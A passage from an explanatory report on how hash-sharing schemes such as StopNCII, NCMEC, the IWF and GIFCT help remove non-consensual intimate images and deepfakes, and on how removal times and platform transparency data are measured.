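Neither study used abuse images. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold such images about running a test, but had received no positive response when they submitted the paper. They used faces instead because faces often appear in abuse material. Faces are also common in intimate images, so their results may be a better guide to sexual deepfakes than a test on product photographs. But most of the celebrities in their collection faced the camera and more than 70% were white, so the images are far less varied than those people upload to a social network.

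Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals for 2024, which Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite as consistent with their estimates. The comparison is loose because Meta's rate is probably a share of the items it acted on, and it would leave out mistakes that moderators caught earlier or that users never appealed.

### How much a person has to check

With 200,000 false matches a day, a service can't treat a match as proof. Suppose 1,000 of the day's 100 million uploads are real copies of listed pictures and the software finds 900 of them. Only 900 of the 200,900 matches would then be correct, or about one in 220. If the service removed everything that matched, nearly all the people affected would have done nothing wrong. Reviewing each match for 30 seconds would take more than 200 moderators working eight-hour shifts.

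A moderator who checks a false match may be looking at a stranger's private photograph. A false match can also lock people out of their accounts while they appeal. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel warn that these users may lose access to personal data and suffer damage to their reputation even if the company later restores the account.

Waiting for several matches before acting is one way to reduce the work. Apple's engineers said that the system the company planned in 2021 for photographs in iCloud, its online storage service, would flag an account only after about 30 matches. That threshold suits a search for people who keep large collections of abuse images, but it would not help Nora, because one picture is enough to harm her.

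The UK hash-matching measures ask certain services to have moderators review "an appropriate proportion" of what the software detects. Ofcom's accompanying *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) sets no percentage. Under the guidance, providers should choose the proportion using documented evidence of how well their system performs, and adjust it regularly.

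How much a provider should review its matches depends partly on how confident it can reasonably be in them. Ofcom expects more review if the provider has set its software to find as many copies as possible or uses unverified hashes, unless other technology checks the content. The provider should also consider the harm to the person shown and to people who come across the picture. Less review may be appropriate if review would delay removal and the provider has good reason to trust its matches. Finally, the provider should consider how a mistake would affect the person who posted the picture, such as by restricting their account or cutting off their income, and how quickly it could reverse the decision.

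Hashes from StopNCII are unverified in this sense. When a network first finds a match with Nora's hash, a moderator may need to decide whether the picture is intimate. If the moderator confirms that it is, the network has reason to trust that hash and could remove later copies with less review. This might spare Nora a good deal of exposure if people are reposting the picture every few hours. The network would still need a reasonably strict threshold, since confirming one match doesn't show that the next picture to match is the same one.

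Ofcom also wants people to check the system as a whole. Moderators should review a sample of matches and the decisions that followed. They are also likely to need to review pictures that the software did not flag but that came to light through user reports, complaints or random sampling. If the software should have caught such a picture, the provider should count it as a missed copy. This would give the provider some idea of its miss rate on real intimate images, which tests on pictures of products and celebrities can't measure.

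## Who shares hashes, and which services use them?

A service can use a hash to stop a re-upload only if it has received that hash. Several organisations collect hashes and pass them to companies, but they differ in who can add an image and whether anyone looks at it first. For adults like Nora, the main scheme is StopNCII.org, which SWGfL and Meta created in 2021.

### How a picture gets onto the StopNCII list

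Nora opens StopNCII.org on her phone and selects her saved copy of the deepfake. According to the site's *FAQ*, she can do this because the picture shows her, she has a copy of it, it is nude or sexual, and she is over 18 in it. SWGfL explicitly accepts deepfakes. Nobody else can submit the picture for her, though a support service can help if she struggles.

Once the site has computed the hash, she can delete the picture. She gets a case number and a PIN, which let her check or withdraw the case. SWGfL doesn't store her name, so nobody can recover the number or the PIN if she loses them. She can hash up to 20 files at a time. If the acquaintance makes another picture later, she has to open a new case.

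SWGfL sends the hash to its partner companies, and later to any company that joins. Each partner applies its own rules to a match. For example, SWGfL counts pictures of people in underwear as intimate, but a partner with a narrower definition might leave such a picture up.

Nora's case page can take three to five days to show any change. It then shows whether a partner has blocked the picture. If she withdraws the case, partners may still act against a picture they already know about.

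It is less clear what happens to copies that were online before the hash arrived. The FAQ describes a check on new uploads, while *How StopNCII.org Works* describes partners searching their systems and repeating the search from time to time. Partners probably differ in how they handle these older copies.

SWGfL never sees the picture, so it can't check that Nora meets the conditions. A politician's aide could hash an embarrassing news photograph, and SWGfL couldn't tell. The safeguard is the moderator at the partner company, who would see that it is an ordinary news photograph and leave it up.

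### Partners, Google and a second hash type

By November 2025, people had opened more than 785,000 cases and the scheme covered 2 million images, according to the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025). That is about 2.5 images per case, and 97% more images than in 2024. The centre, which SWGfL runs with two other charities, describes these images as protected, but the 2 million are images that people have hashed, not copies that partners have blocked.

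The partners include Meta, Reddit, Snap, X, Microsoft's Bing, Pornhub and OnlyFans, according to Engadget's *Google will upgrade its revenge porn defenses*. Bluesky and F2F.com joined in November 2025. SWGfL has two levels of membership, *Programme Partners* and *Approved Participants*. Companies at both levels use the hashes, but only Programme Partners commit to joining working groups and helping to develop the scheme.

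A small service may not have the staff to connect directly to the hash list. *Supporters*, SWGfL's list of the scheme's backers, includes three firms that help other organisations use the hashes: Resolver, Cinder and SafetyKit. Organisations can also contribute hashes through Cinder and SafetyKit, which could help Nora. If the first network added the hash after its moderators confirmed that her picture broke the rules, other networks would receive a checked hash, and she wouldn't need to save a copy of the deepfake. SWGfL named this kind of sharing as a priority for 2026, so it was probably not yet routine in late 2025.

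In 2025, Google announced that it would use StopNCII hashes in its search engine. Unlike a social network, a search engine can check the hashes against images on sites that have never joined StopNCII, because it indexes those sites. If Google recognised Nora's picture on the forum, it could drop the picture from its results without a request from her.

StopNCII at first used only PDQ to hash photographs. Microsoft added PhotoDNA in 2024, and SWGfL says this enabled more platforms to join. Pictures hashed before then presumably have only PDQ hashes on the list.

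The scheme still uses MD5 for videos. SWGfL suggests also hashing a few screenshots of a video, since the video's hash doesn't cover its thumbnail. A screenshot hash might catch the thumbnail, but it won't stop the video itself unless the partner also compares the video's frames.

### The lists for child abuse and terrorist material

Three other organisations run longer-established lists. NCMEC, the US centre that receives companies' reports of child sexual abuse material, has one list that its analysts compile and another, Take It Down, to which young people submit hashes themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed. GIFCT, a consortium of technology companies against terrorism, runs a hash-sharing database for its members.

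| List | Who adds an item | Check before listing | Who uses the list | AI-generated material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StopNCII | The adult shown, and some organisations | None for hashes from the person shown | Companies that SWGfL has accepted | Yes |
| Take It Down | The person shown, if under 18 in the image | None | Participating companies | Rules don't mention it |
| NCMEC's analyst list | NCMEC | At least three reviews | 78 services | No published breakdown |
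| IWF Hash List | IWF assessors | Human grading and quality checks | 54 members | No published breakdown |
| GIFCT database | Member companies | Left mainly to the company | GIFCT members | Unclear |

Many of the files NCMEC receives are duplicates. Companies sent it 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025, according to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, but only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were distinct. Pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Hash matching saves the most work on repeated material like this.

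NCMEC's analysts review an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list for companies. By the end of 2025, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes. NCMEC has also classified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated abuse material since 2023. Their hashes can technically go on the same list, but NCMEC doesn't report how many are there.

NCMEC also hosts schemes through which hotlines and companies share hashes of *suspected* abuse material, as it explains in its policy summary *Briefly*. Google, for example, contributes hashes to NCMEC's database, according to its *Transparency Report*. A company that receives hashes from several sources therefore needs to track where each one came from.

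The IWF began hashing images in 2015, and its assessors grade every item by eye. In 2025 they assessed 514,831 images and videos and added 317,101 new ones to the list, bringing the total to 3,224,085, according to IWF's *All-time hash data*. They re-examined the other items to check or complete existing records. The assessors also record the type of sexual activity each item shows, so that a company or police force can select the items that are illegal under its own country's law. Because assessors grade what a picture shows, the list may well include realistic AI-generated pictures, but the published totals don't separate them from photographs.

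This careful grading takes time. StopNCII can add Nora's hash within minutes because nobody reviews it, while the IWF and NCMEC can add an item only after trained staff have looked at it. Their review gives companies good reason to trust a match. Critics still worry that someone could add hashes of other content to such a list, by accident or under pressure from a government. Outsiders would find this hard to notice because they can't see the pictures behind the hashes and in most countries couldn't lawfully look at them.

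Take It Down resembles StopNCII, which shared its technology with NCMEC. A young person's device computes the hash, and NCMEC passes it to participating companies. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. The 2023 total was about 89,000 hashes. The service is anonymous, so NCMEC can't tell users when a company finds their picture, whereas StopNCII users can check their case page.

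Take It Down doesn't fit deepfakes well. NCMEC describes it as a service for people who were under 18 when an image "was taken", and tells them to submit the image from the device that took it. It warns them not to download an image in order to hash it. A teenager whose classmate made a fake nude of her doesn't have that device and probably has no copy. NCMEC directs people without the original device to its CyberTipline or its phone line, where staff can help get the picture taken down.

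GIFCT's members add hashes to its database, so the quality of an entry depends largely on the company that made it. Terrorist content can also be harder to judge than child abuse images, which are illegal in nearly any setting, because more depends on the context of the post. A working group has reviewed the rules for what belongs in the database and recommended changes to make it more accurate and transparent. GIFCT planned to make these changes during 2025, according to its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*.

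GIFCT also has a procedure for sharing information quickly after a violent attack that has a significant online side, such as footage the attacker filmed. It used the procedure seven times in 2024 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2024*) and 14 times in 2025 (GIFCT, *Our Impact in 2025*, 2026). Such attacks soon become public knowledge, so companies know when to start looking, whereas often only the victim of a sexual deepfake knows there is anything to look for.

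### Which hashes companies use

The best figures on adoption come from the *Annual transparency report 2025* of the Tech Coalition, a group of 60 companies that work together against child sexual exploitation. The report gives the results of the group's yearly member survey, which 57 companies answered for 2025.

| Technology for images | Members using it | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| PhotoDNA | 37 | 65% |
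| Safer, from the non-profit Thorn | 21 | 37% |
| A company's own hashing system | 17 | 30% |
| PDQ | 13 | 23% |

Many companies use more than one hashing system, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The survey covers child abuse material, not adult intimate images, but companies are likely to reuse software they already run. Nearly three times as many members use PhotoDNA as PDQ, which helps explain why StopNCII's addition of PhotoDNA mattered. Before 2024, a company that had only PhotoDNA would have needed a second system to match any StopNCII hashes.

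Companies also choose which hash lists to use. Twenty-two members compared uploads with the IWF's list, 18 with Thorn's and eight with that of Project Arachnid, a Canadian scheme. Eighteen keep their own lists, so a picture that one company has removed and hashed for its own use may be missing from every other company's list.

Video coverage is weaker. Fifteen members used Thorn's video hashing, 12 used Google's CSAI Match and 10 used PhotoDNA for Video. Thirteen had no video hashing, down from 17 a year earlier. Few had adopted TMK+PDQF, the Meta method that GIFCT was using for its videos by 2023, so a company in both groups may need different software for each.

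The shared lists are also short of videos. Videos made up about a third of the distinct images and videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, but only 5% of the items on the IWF's list. The two organisations get their material in different ways, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large probably means many known videos circulate without an IWF hash.

NCMEC and its partners have made more progress with incompatible formats. They have rehashed more than 784,000 known abuse videos for Google's and Meta's systems, 435,000 of them in 2025. StopNCII's collection can't be rehashed this way because StopNCII holds no original files.

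### Lantern and signals about accounts

A hash identifies a picture but not the person who posts it. If a network bans Nora's acquaintance, he can open an account elsewhere and upload a new image that isn't on the StopNCII list. In child protection, the Tech Coalition addresses this problem with its Lantern programme, which lets companies share information about suspicious accounts as well as content.

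A company that finds child sexual exploitation first acts on its own service. It can then share a *signal* through Lantern. A signal may be an account name, a web address, a pattern of behaviour or a hash. Other companies can check whether the signal matches anything on their services, investigate and decide what to do. As of December 2023, about 40% of the signals in Lantern were hashes.

In one case, police asked Meta for information about a man who was sharing abuse material he had produced. Meta investigated, reported the case to NCMEC and shared signals through Lantern. Block, which runs the payment service Cash App, used those signals to find 18 accounts that it linked to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Microsoft took action against several Xbox accounts, and police later made arrests. A hash list would not have connected the payment and games accounts, because the link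 between them was the people involved, not a picture.

Thirty-one companies shared nearly a million signals in 2025. According to the Tech Coalition, these contributed to action against 31,504 accounts, 27,646 web addresses and 17,778 pieces of content, about 77,000 in all. The Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* also gives a figure of more than 350,000 enforcement actions to which Lantern contributed. The larger figure may cover several years or count actions differently. The smaller figure works out to about one action for every 13 signals, though a signal can lead to several actions or to none.

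AI-related signals are still a small part of this exchange. Companies shared 5,000 of them in 2025, 17 times as many as in 2024 but only about 0.5% of the total, according to the Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025*.

A programme like Lantern for adult intimate images would face harder cases. A company that learns of an account suspected of child abuse has a clear reason to investigate it. An account that posted one adult picture without consent might belong to a serial abuser, or to someone who reposted it believing that the woman had published it herself. If companies shared such accounts widely, a mistake by one could lock a person out of several services at once. StopNCII avoids this risk because it shares only hashes, but each network then has to identify an abusive acquaintance on its own.

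### Who stays outside, and what nobody counts

More than 2,000 companies are registered to report to NCMEC, and 78 receive the hash list that its analysts compile. Some of the others don't need it because they don't host pictures, and some may get hashes from the IWF or Thorn instead. But using the lists has mostly been voluntary, so adoption is probably lower outside the Tech Coalition, whose members chose to join a child-safety group. That has begun to change in the UK, where Ofcom's rules now extend hash matching for child abuse material to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

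The legal basis for voluntary matching in the EU has become less certain. A temporary framework allowed companies to carry out certain kinds of voluntary detection, but legislators let it lapse before agreeing on a permanent law on child sexual abuse, according to Digital Watch's *IWF data shows 63% of global child abuse content hosted*.

Some services have decided against hash matching. Apple abandoned its plan to match images with NeuralHash after criticism from privacy groups. Encrypted messaging services don't take part in StopNCII or Take It Down, since they mostly can't see the images their users send.

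Even for the services that take part, published figures rarely show results. SWGfL publishes the number of images hashed and cases opened, and NCMEC publishes the number of hashes and of services that receive them, but these figures don't show how often a match led to a removal. SWGfL could probably produce at least a partial count, because its case pages show users whether a partner has blocked their image. Publishing a total for each partner would let outsiders see which partners find matches and which have only joined.

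NCMEC notes that companies don't usually publish how many abuse images each technology detected. Google is a partial exception. It estimates that about 90% of the imagery it reports to NCMEC is already known. That suggests hash matching finds most of what Google reports, but the estimate doesn't measure what share of known images Google catches.

Meta has reported that it found between 90% and 99% of the child sexual exploitation content it acted on before any user reported it. This figure combines hash matches with matches from classifiers, programs that try to recognise abuse in pictures nobody has seen before. It leaves out content that neither Meta nor its users found. Nora needs to know what share of attempts to repost a listed picture partners block, but no partner publishes that figure.

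### What a hash reveals about the picture

SWGfL and NCMEC can ask frightened people to take part because the picture never leaves the device. But Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024) found in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* that a perceptual hash can reveal something of the original image. They concluded that operators should guard hashes almost as carefully as the pictures, since a dishonest employee or an intruder at a company that receives the list could misuse the hashes.

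The researchers wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 and had received no reply when they published. In July 2026, NCMEC still assured users on its Take It Down site that nobody could recreate an image from its hash. SWGfL says that partners may use hashes only for matching, and that its service keeps no names, deletes any email address after three days and doesn't connect its 30-day log of internet addresses with users' cases. These measures help by making it harder to link a hash to a name, but they don't change what the hash contains, and a recognisable face recreated from it may be enough to identify someone.

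Hawkes and colleagues propose *private set intersection*, a technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. Suppose Nora submits one hash and a network holds the hashes of 3 billion pictures. If the network has her picture, it learns which one it is and can review it; otherwise it learns nothing about her hash. With today's schemes, every partner receives the hash whether or not the picture appears on its service.

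The technique isn't ready for this use. Existing protocols need a lot of computing and communication when one list has billions of entries. Faster versions exist for lists of very unequal length, and others let an independent organisation such as NCMEC do part of the work, but the researchers knew of none that did both and planned to design one. Ordinary versions also find only identical entries, while perceptual matching needs to find similar ones. The comparison would have to run again as people uploaded new pictures, or it would miss the stranger who reposts Nora's picture a month later.

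Private matching doesn't settle the argument about who controls a list. Apple's abandoned plan for iCloud photographs used a form of the same technique, and critics objected that outsiders couldn't verify what the encrypted list contained. This is less of a problem for StopNCII, because moderators at its partners check the matches.

For now, a victim has to decide whether the protection is worth the exposure. Nora's picture is already public, so its hash reveals little that a stranger couldn't find by searching for her name. Royal Holloway's *Research reveals image-based sexual abuse removal tools are vulnerable to Generative AI* (2024), the university's summary of the study, also distinguishes images that are already online from those that aren't.

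Deciding whether to submit a hash is harder for someone whose picture is still private. SWGfL recommends opening a case if someone is threatening to share an image, or if the person is worried that someone might. Hawkes and colleagues would reserve early submission for people with serious reasons to expect that the image will soon appear on a partner company's service. Both would probably advise someone who is being blackmailed to submit the hash, since blocking the picture in advance can take away much of the blackmailer's power. They disagree about a person who has fallen out with a former partner but has received no threat. That person's decision depends on how likely the former partner is to post the picture and how likely someone is to misuse the hash list, and the person has little evidence about either.

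## How long does removal take?

If hash matching doesn't block a picture at upload, someone usually has to find it, report it and wait for its removal. Published figures for that wait range from a few hours to several months. Some hosts act much faster than others, but the figures also vary because organisations measure different periods.

### When the clock starts and stops

Removal time usually means the time from when content is reported to when it disappears. Suppose the acquaintance posts Nora's picture at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Nora reports it at 9 a.m. on Wednesday but leaves out a detail the form requires, which she supplies at 3 p.m. on Thursday. At 8 p.m. on Friday the network's software flags the picture, and a moderator deletes it an hour later.

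| The clock starts when | Removal time |
|---|---|
| The acquaintance posts the picture | 108 hours |
| Nora first reports it | 60 hours |
| Nora completes a valid report | 30 hours |
| The network's software flags it | 1 hour |

All four figures are correct, but the choice between them can decide whether a company has met a deadline. The 48-hour limit in US law starts from a valid report, as Hindi (2026) notes in *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*, so the network in this example is well within it. Ofcom (2026) describes the UK duty as removal within 48 hours of a report. If Nora's incomplete first report counts, the network missed that deadline by 12 hours.

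The 108 hours matter most to Nora because strangers could open the picture that whole time. But outsiders can rarely measure removal time from the moment of posting. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection explains in *Project Arachnid* (2021) that a hotline knows when it sent a notice, but only the company knows how long the image had already been online.

Removal times can also be hard to measure because it isn't always clear why an image disappeared. The host may have removed it, the person who posted it may have deleted it, or the whole site may have gone offline. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied images that Grok, the chatbot built into X, generated in public conversations in early 2026. Their software couldn't load the images from 1,436 of 51,477 conversations. They suggest that either users or X's moderators had removed them, and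 outsiders can't easily tell which.

Organisations also summarise removal times differently. A few very slow cases can raise the mean a lot while hardly moving the median. A picture that never comes down has no removal time, so an average that covers only completed removals leaves out the worst failures.

### A test of two reporting forms

Researchers who post the pictures themselves know exactly when they went up. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this on X with AI-generated nudes of five women who don't exist. They ran each face through facial-recognition and reverse-image searches to make sure it didn't resemble a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new accounts, for a total of 50 posts.

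The researchers reported 25 posts through X's form for non-consensual nudity. They reported the other 25 as copyright violations under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that requires hosts to remove infringing material promptly. In both messages, the sender stated that they did not consent to the post and wanted it removed. The researchers added legal wording to the copyright message because X had asked for more information after receiving a shorter version in a trial run.

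X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, with a mean of 20.3 hours. It removed none of the pictures in the nudity group during the 21 days of observation and didn't reply to the reports. It temporarily suspended all five accounts in the copyright group and took no action against the other five.

These times are counted from the report. The researchers first gave X a chance to find the pictures unprompted, waiting 10 to 12 days before sending the nudity reports and 17 to 19 days before sending the copyright reports. Counted from posting, the "25-hour" removals took between two and three weeks, and the pictures in the nudity group were online for at least a month.

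The 50 posts contain only five different pictures, so the sample is effectively smaller than 50. X removed all the copies of one woman's picture within minutes of each other, so its staff or software probably handled them as one case. If the 25 nudity reports were independent, zero removals would suggest that X removes fewer than about 11% of such pictures within three weeks. If they amounted to five cases, the true rate could be as high as about 45%. Counted the same way, the copyright reports would be five removals out of five, which would still suggest a rate above 55%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two forms.

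Other features of the test may have affected the result. The accounts were one to two weeks old, and each post drew about eight views in three weeks. A picture that thousands of people saw might have attracted more reports and a quicker response. X's nudity form also asks for official identification, which the copyright form doesn't, and X may have discounted reports from people it couldn't verify. All five pictures showed young white women, so the test can't show whether X treats other victims differently.

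A copyright complaint is a poor substitute for a working nudity form. The photographer normally owns the copyright in a photograph, so Nora probably couldn't claim copyright in the portrait on her employer's website, let alone in a fake that someone else made from it. X also passes the reporter's name, email address and street address to the person who posted the picture, which someone being harassed has good reason to avoid.

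In trial runs, X left identical copies online after one was reported, even when the same account had posted them. The US removal law now covers identical copies as well as the reported post, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the test since that law's removal duty took effect in May 2026. When Fontana and colleagues described X's reporting system that November, they still relied on the 2024 results. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, looked for reporting forms on 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline, but it didn't measure how quickly the companies respond to reports.

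Li, the audit's lead author, thinks the law could work where it backs reports with legal pressure, since the copyright result suggests that X responds to such pressure. She also expects that some legitimate content may be removed.

### Hotlines: quick medians and slow tails

Hotlines send far more reports than any audit, though most of their data concern child sexual abuse material. The Canadian Centre's figures for 2018 to 2020 are the most detailed. Its Project Arachnid software crawls web pages known to carry such material and compares the files with a list of verified images. When it finds a match, it sends the host a removal notice, then checks every 24 hours and sends another until the image is gone.

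The Centre counts removal time from the notice to the last day the software found the image at the same address, and rounds anything under a day up to one day. The median was one day, but one image in ten took 42 days or longer. The Centre sent an average of about six notices per item. Results varied greatly between companies.

| Company or service | Median | Time within which 90% of items were gone |
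|---|---|---|
| All | 1 day | 42 days |
| An image host | 1 day | 1 day |
| A content delivery network | 1 day | 27 days |
| A hosting company | 6 days | 60 days |
| Another hosting company | 27 days | 127 days |
| A network of child exploitation forums | 1 day | 138 days |

The forums in the last row mostly ignored the Centre's notices, yet their median removal time is as short as the image host's. This is probably because their internet hosting companies eventually withdrew service, which took large numbers of images offline at once. An image that the software found shortly before a shutdown would count as a fast removal, even though the forum's owner had done nothing.

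The data also leave out some images that disappeared quickly, before an analyst reached them, because the Centre never sent a notice or began timing their removal. Software found suspect files much faster than people could assess them, and by 2021 the Centre had a backlog of more than 32.8 million. The crawler can't access most social networks, so its results describe smaller image hosts and hosting companies better than services like Instagram.

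Images of older teenagers stayed up longer than images of younger children. The median removal time was two days for older teenagers and one day for younger children, and the slowest 10% of removals took at least 56 days and 40 days respectively. The Centre suggests that some companies doubt whether a teenager who looks physically mature is under 18. One company argued that a girl in a set of nude photographs was an adult, though she was 15 when they were taken. The company removed them all, but one took nine days.

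Removal often didn't last. Of the images and videos in the Centre's notices, 48% had already been reported to the same company. The Centre looked for repeats with a cryptographic hash, so it missed altered copies, but its count may include images that a company had refused to take down.

The share of repeat images rose from 20.7% in 2018 to 54.9% in 2020, but this doesn't prove that companies got worse at blocking re-uploads. The longer the Centre deals with a company, the more images it has already reported there, so the next one is more likely to be a repeat. These figures are also several years old. The Centre announced in *Disrupting the worldwide spread of child sexual abuse material* that it had sent nearly 50 million notices by the system's eighth year, compared with 3.8 million in the three years of the study.

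NCMEC sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025 and reports an average take-down time of 2.6 days. This can't be compared directly with the Canadian median of one day, because long delays raise an average more than a median. If a tenth of the Canadian items took at least 42 days and the rest took at least one, their average would be at least 5.1 days.

NCMEC's average may be lower because the companies it contacts respond faster, or because of which cases it counts. It publishes separate lists of notices that led to removal and notices that didn't, and it doesn't explain whether the average includes images that are still online.

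The slowest recent removal times come from INHOPE, a network of 57 hotlines in 52 countries. Its members passed 76% of web addresses to a hosting provider on the day they processed them, according to INHOPE's *Annual Report 2025*. Of the addresses that came down, only 10% did so within a day, while 21% took two to seven days and 69% took longer than a week.

INHOPE also gives a much more favorable comparison, crediting local hotlines with cutting removal times to "as little as 1.4 days", from up to 41 days in places without one. The 1.4 days can't be the average for the whole network in 2025. If 69% of addresses took more than seven days, the average must be above 4.8 days even with the rest removed instantly. The figure may describe the fastest cases. It could also measure how quickly hotlines react, since INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) calls the same number a "response time". Countries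 with a hotline may also have stricter laws or more cooperative hosts, so hotlines may not explain the whole gap.

INHOPE warns that staff log these times by hand and give the task low priority, so actual removal may be faster. Some of the delay is probably real, though. Forums accounted for 62% of reports in 2025, more than double their share the year before, and INHOPE says operators often relaunch them with a new host immediately after a takedown.

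For intimate images of adults, the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline publishes how many images came down but not how long removal took. Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025* counts 20,841 images that the helpline reported for people who first made contact that year, and another 4,165 for older cases. Over 94% had come down when the report was written. The helpline recorded only 63 reports of synthetic sexual images being shared, so its success rate is mostly evidence about real photographs.

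One person's case can take a long time even if each site acts promptly. Women who contacted the helpline had an average of 10.9 images to report. The images were most often on general pornography sites, and Mortimer notes that people copy them from one site to another, so staff have to report them repeatedly. If Nora finds her images on ten sites over two months, the whole removal will take her about two months, even if each site takes only a day.

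### Who sends the report

Helpline staff got more than 94% of images removed, while the researchers' nudity reports on X led to no removals within 21 days. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the helpline deals with many sites and has no 21-day cut-off. Its staff also know what each form needs and can keep pressing a company that doesn't answer, and platforms may treat reports from known organisations differently.

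Some evidence comes from hate speech. *ME 2026*, a monitoring exercise by the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), covers more than 2,000 reports to large social networks. The monitors found that platforms responded differently to reports from ordinary users and reports from recognised partner organisations. They also found that platforms were increasingly blocking a post in one country or showing it to fewer people instead of deleting it. Someone checking from inside that country might record a blocked post as removed while people elsewhere could still read it.

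Under the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must give priority to reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations that national regulators have recognised for their expertise in illegal content. Hungary's media authority, NMHH, runs a hotline with this status and says in its *Internet Hotline Annual Report 2025* (2025) that platforms now give the hotline's reports greater priority. It doesn't publish response times that would show how much faster platforms respond.

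EU law doesn't require trusted flaggers to report how long hosting providers take to act on their notices. The *Rapport de Transparence 2025* (2026) from Point de Contact, a French hotline, sets out the minimum contents of a trusted flagger's annual report. The flagger must count its notices by hosting provider, by type of content and by the action the provider took.

### What platforms declare to the EU

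The Digital Services Act also requires platforms that remove or restrict a post to send a *statement of reasons* to a public database run by the European Commission. The statement gives details such as the grounds for the decision and whether software was involved. Platforms also publish periodic reports with totals, which researchers can check against the database.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares 630 million statements from eight large platforms in the second half of 2025 with the platforms' first reports under a common EU format. All eight platforms had data quality problems.

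Researchers can use the statements to calculate the time from posting to the platform's decision. For Pinterest, the median was 372 days. Pinterest took nearly all these actions on its own initiative, so it may have been clearing out old posts that nobody had reported rather than ignoring complaints for a year.

At the opposite extreme, X consistently declared a delay of zero, according to *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025). It also declared that people, not software, had detected the posts and made the decisions. On other platforms, short delays go together with heavy use of automation. X may have used automation without declaring it, or entered dates that don't reflect when users posted the content. Trujillo and colleagues found much the same contradiction in the data for late 2025.

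Even an accurate database would make removal look faster than it is, because platforms file a statement only after they act. The 25 pictures that X left online in the audit would produce no entries. A platform that removed one reported picture in an hour and ignored 99 others could show a median delay of an hour.

The researchers also compared the number of actions that platforms took after someone reported illegal content. This is the category closest to Nora's case.

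| Platform | Actions in its own report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 155,213 | 186,213 |
| TikTok | 95,993 | 59,412 |
| YouTube | 418,761 | 210,933 |
| Snapchat | 2,961 | 1,755,538 |
| X | 388,095 | None |

These counts exclude actions that followed a trusted flagger's notice. The two columns should match, and Facebook's figures nearly do, but Snapchat's database figure is almost 600 times the number in its report. X reported hundreds of thousands of actions but filed no statements about them, so the database has no data on how long X takes to act on a user's notice.

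Some platforms were also slow to submit their statements, which the law requires "without undue delay". LinkedIn and Snapchat generally submitted theirs on the day of the decision, but TikTok's median delay was 17.6 days and X's was 30.9 days. These delays began after the decision, so they don't measure how long harmful posts stayed online, but regulators and researchers may be working with information that is weeks out of date.

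Platforms supply the data themselves, so they can disclose selectively and still formally comply with the rules, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025). Research summarised in *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that many of the most informative fields are optional and that platforms often leave them blank.

Outsiders can't fill these gaps by looking at the posts, because platforms don't include the moderated content in their statements. The Digital Services Act also lets researchers request data from platforms, but *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that this access hasn't been reliable. If a network removed Nora's picture and filed a statement, a researcher might find an entry with a date and a category, but couldn't connect it to her picture to check when she had reported it or whether it was gone.

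## How much exposure does a fast removal prevent?

Removing a post prevents only the views it has not yet received, so the value of speed depends on how quickly people lose interest. Suppose attention to a post halves every h hours. The share of its lifetime views still to come at hour t is then

S = 2^(−t/h)

If a service removes the post at hour t, S is also the share of exposure the removal prevents. A removal 48 hours after posting prevents almost nothing if attention has a half-life of one hour, because attention has already halved 48 times. The same removal prevents 25% of the views if the half-life is 24 hours, and about 82% if it is seven days.

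The formula assumes that a post's audience shrinks smoothly from the start and that nobody copies the post. Even so, it shows how much the effect of a fast removal depends on the service. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026) estimates how long an average post takes to collect half of its likes, shares and comments. Putting those half-lives into the formula gives the share of engagement still to come at three possible removal times.

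| Service | Half-life | Removed after 1 hour | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 52 minutes | 45% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Facebook | 86 minutes | 62% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| Instagram | 18 hours | 96% | 40% | 16% |
| YouTube | 10.6 days | Over 99% | 94% | 88% |

Graffius is a consultant who compiles the half-lives from many sources, some of them commercial, so outsiders can't easily check them. The half-lives also measure engagement, which may not follow the same curve as views.

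### Real posts fade unevenly

On fast services, the formula underestimates how much exposure late removal prevents. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets over 11 hours and again after a day. The median tweet received half of its first-day views within about 80 minutes. If new views had kept halving at that rate, tweets would have gained almost none after the first day. But in another, larger sample, 34% of tweets gained more than 10% in views over the next two days, and 5.5% gained more than 50%.

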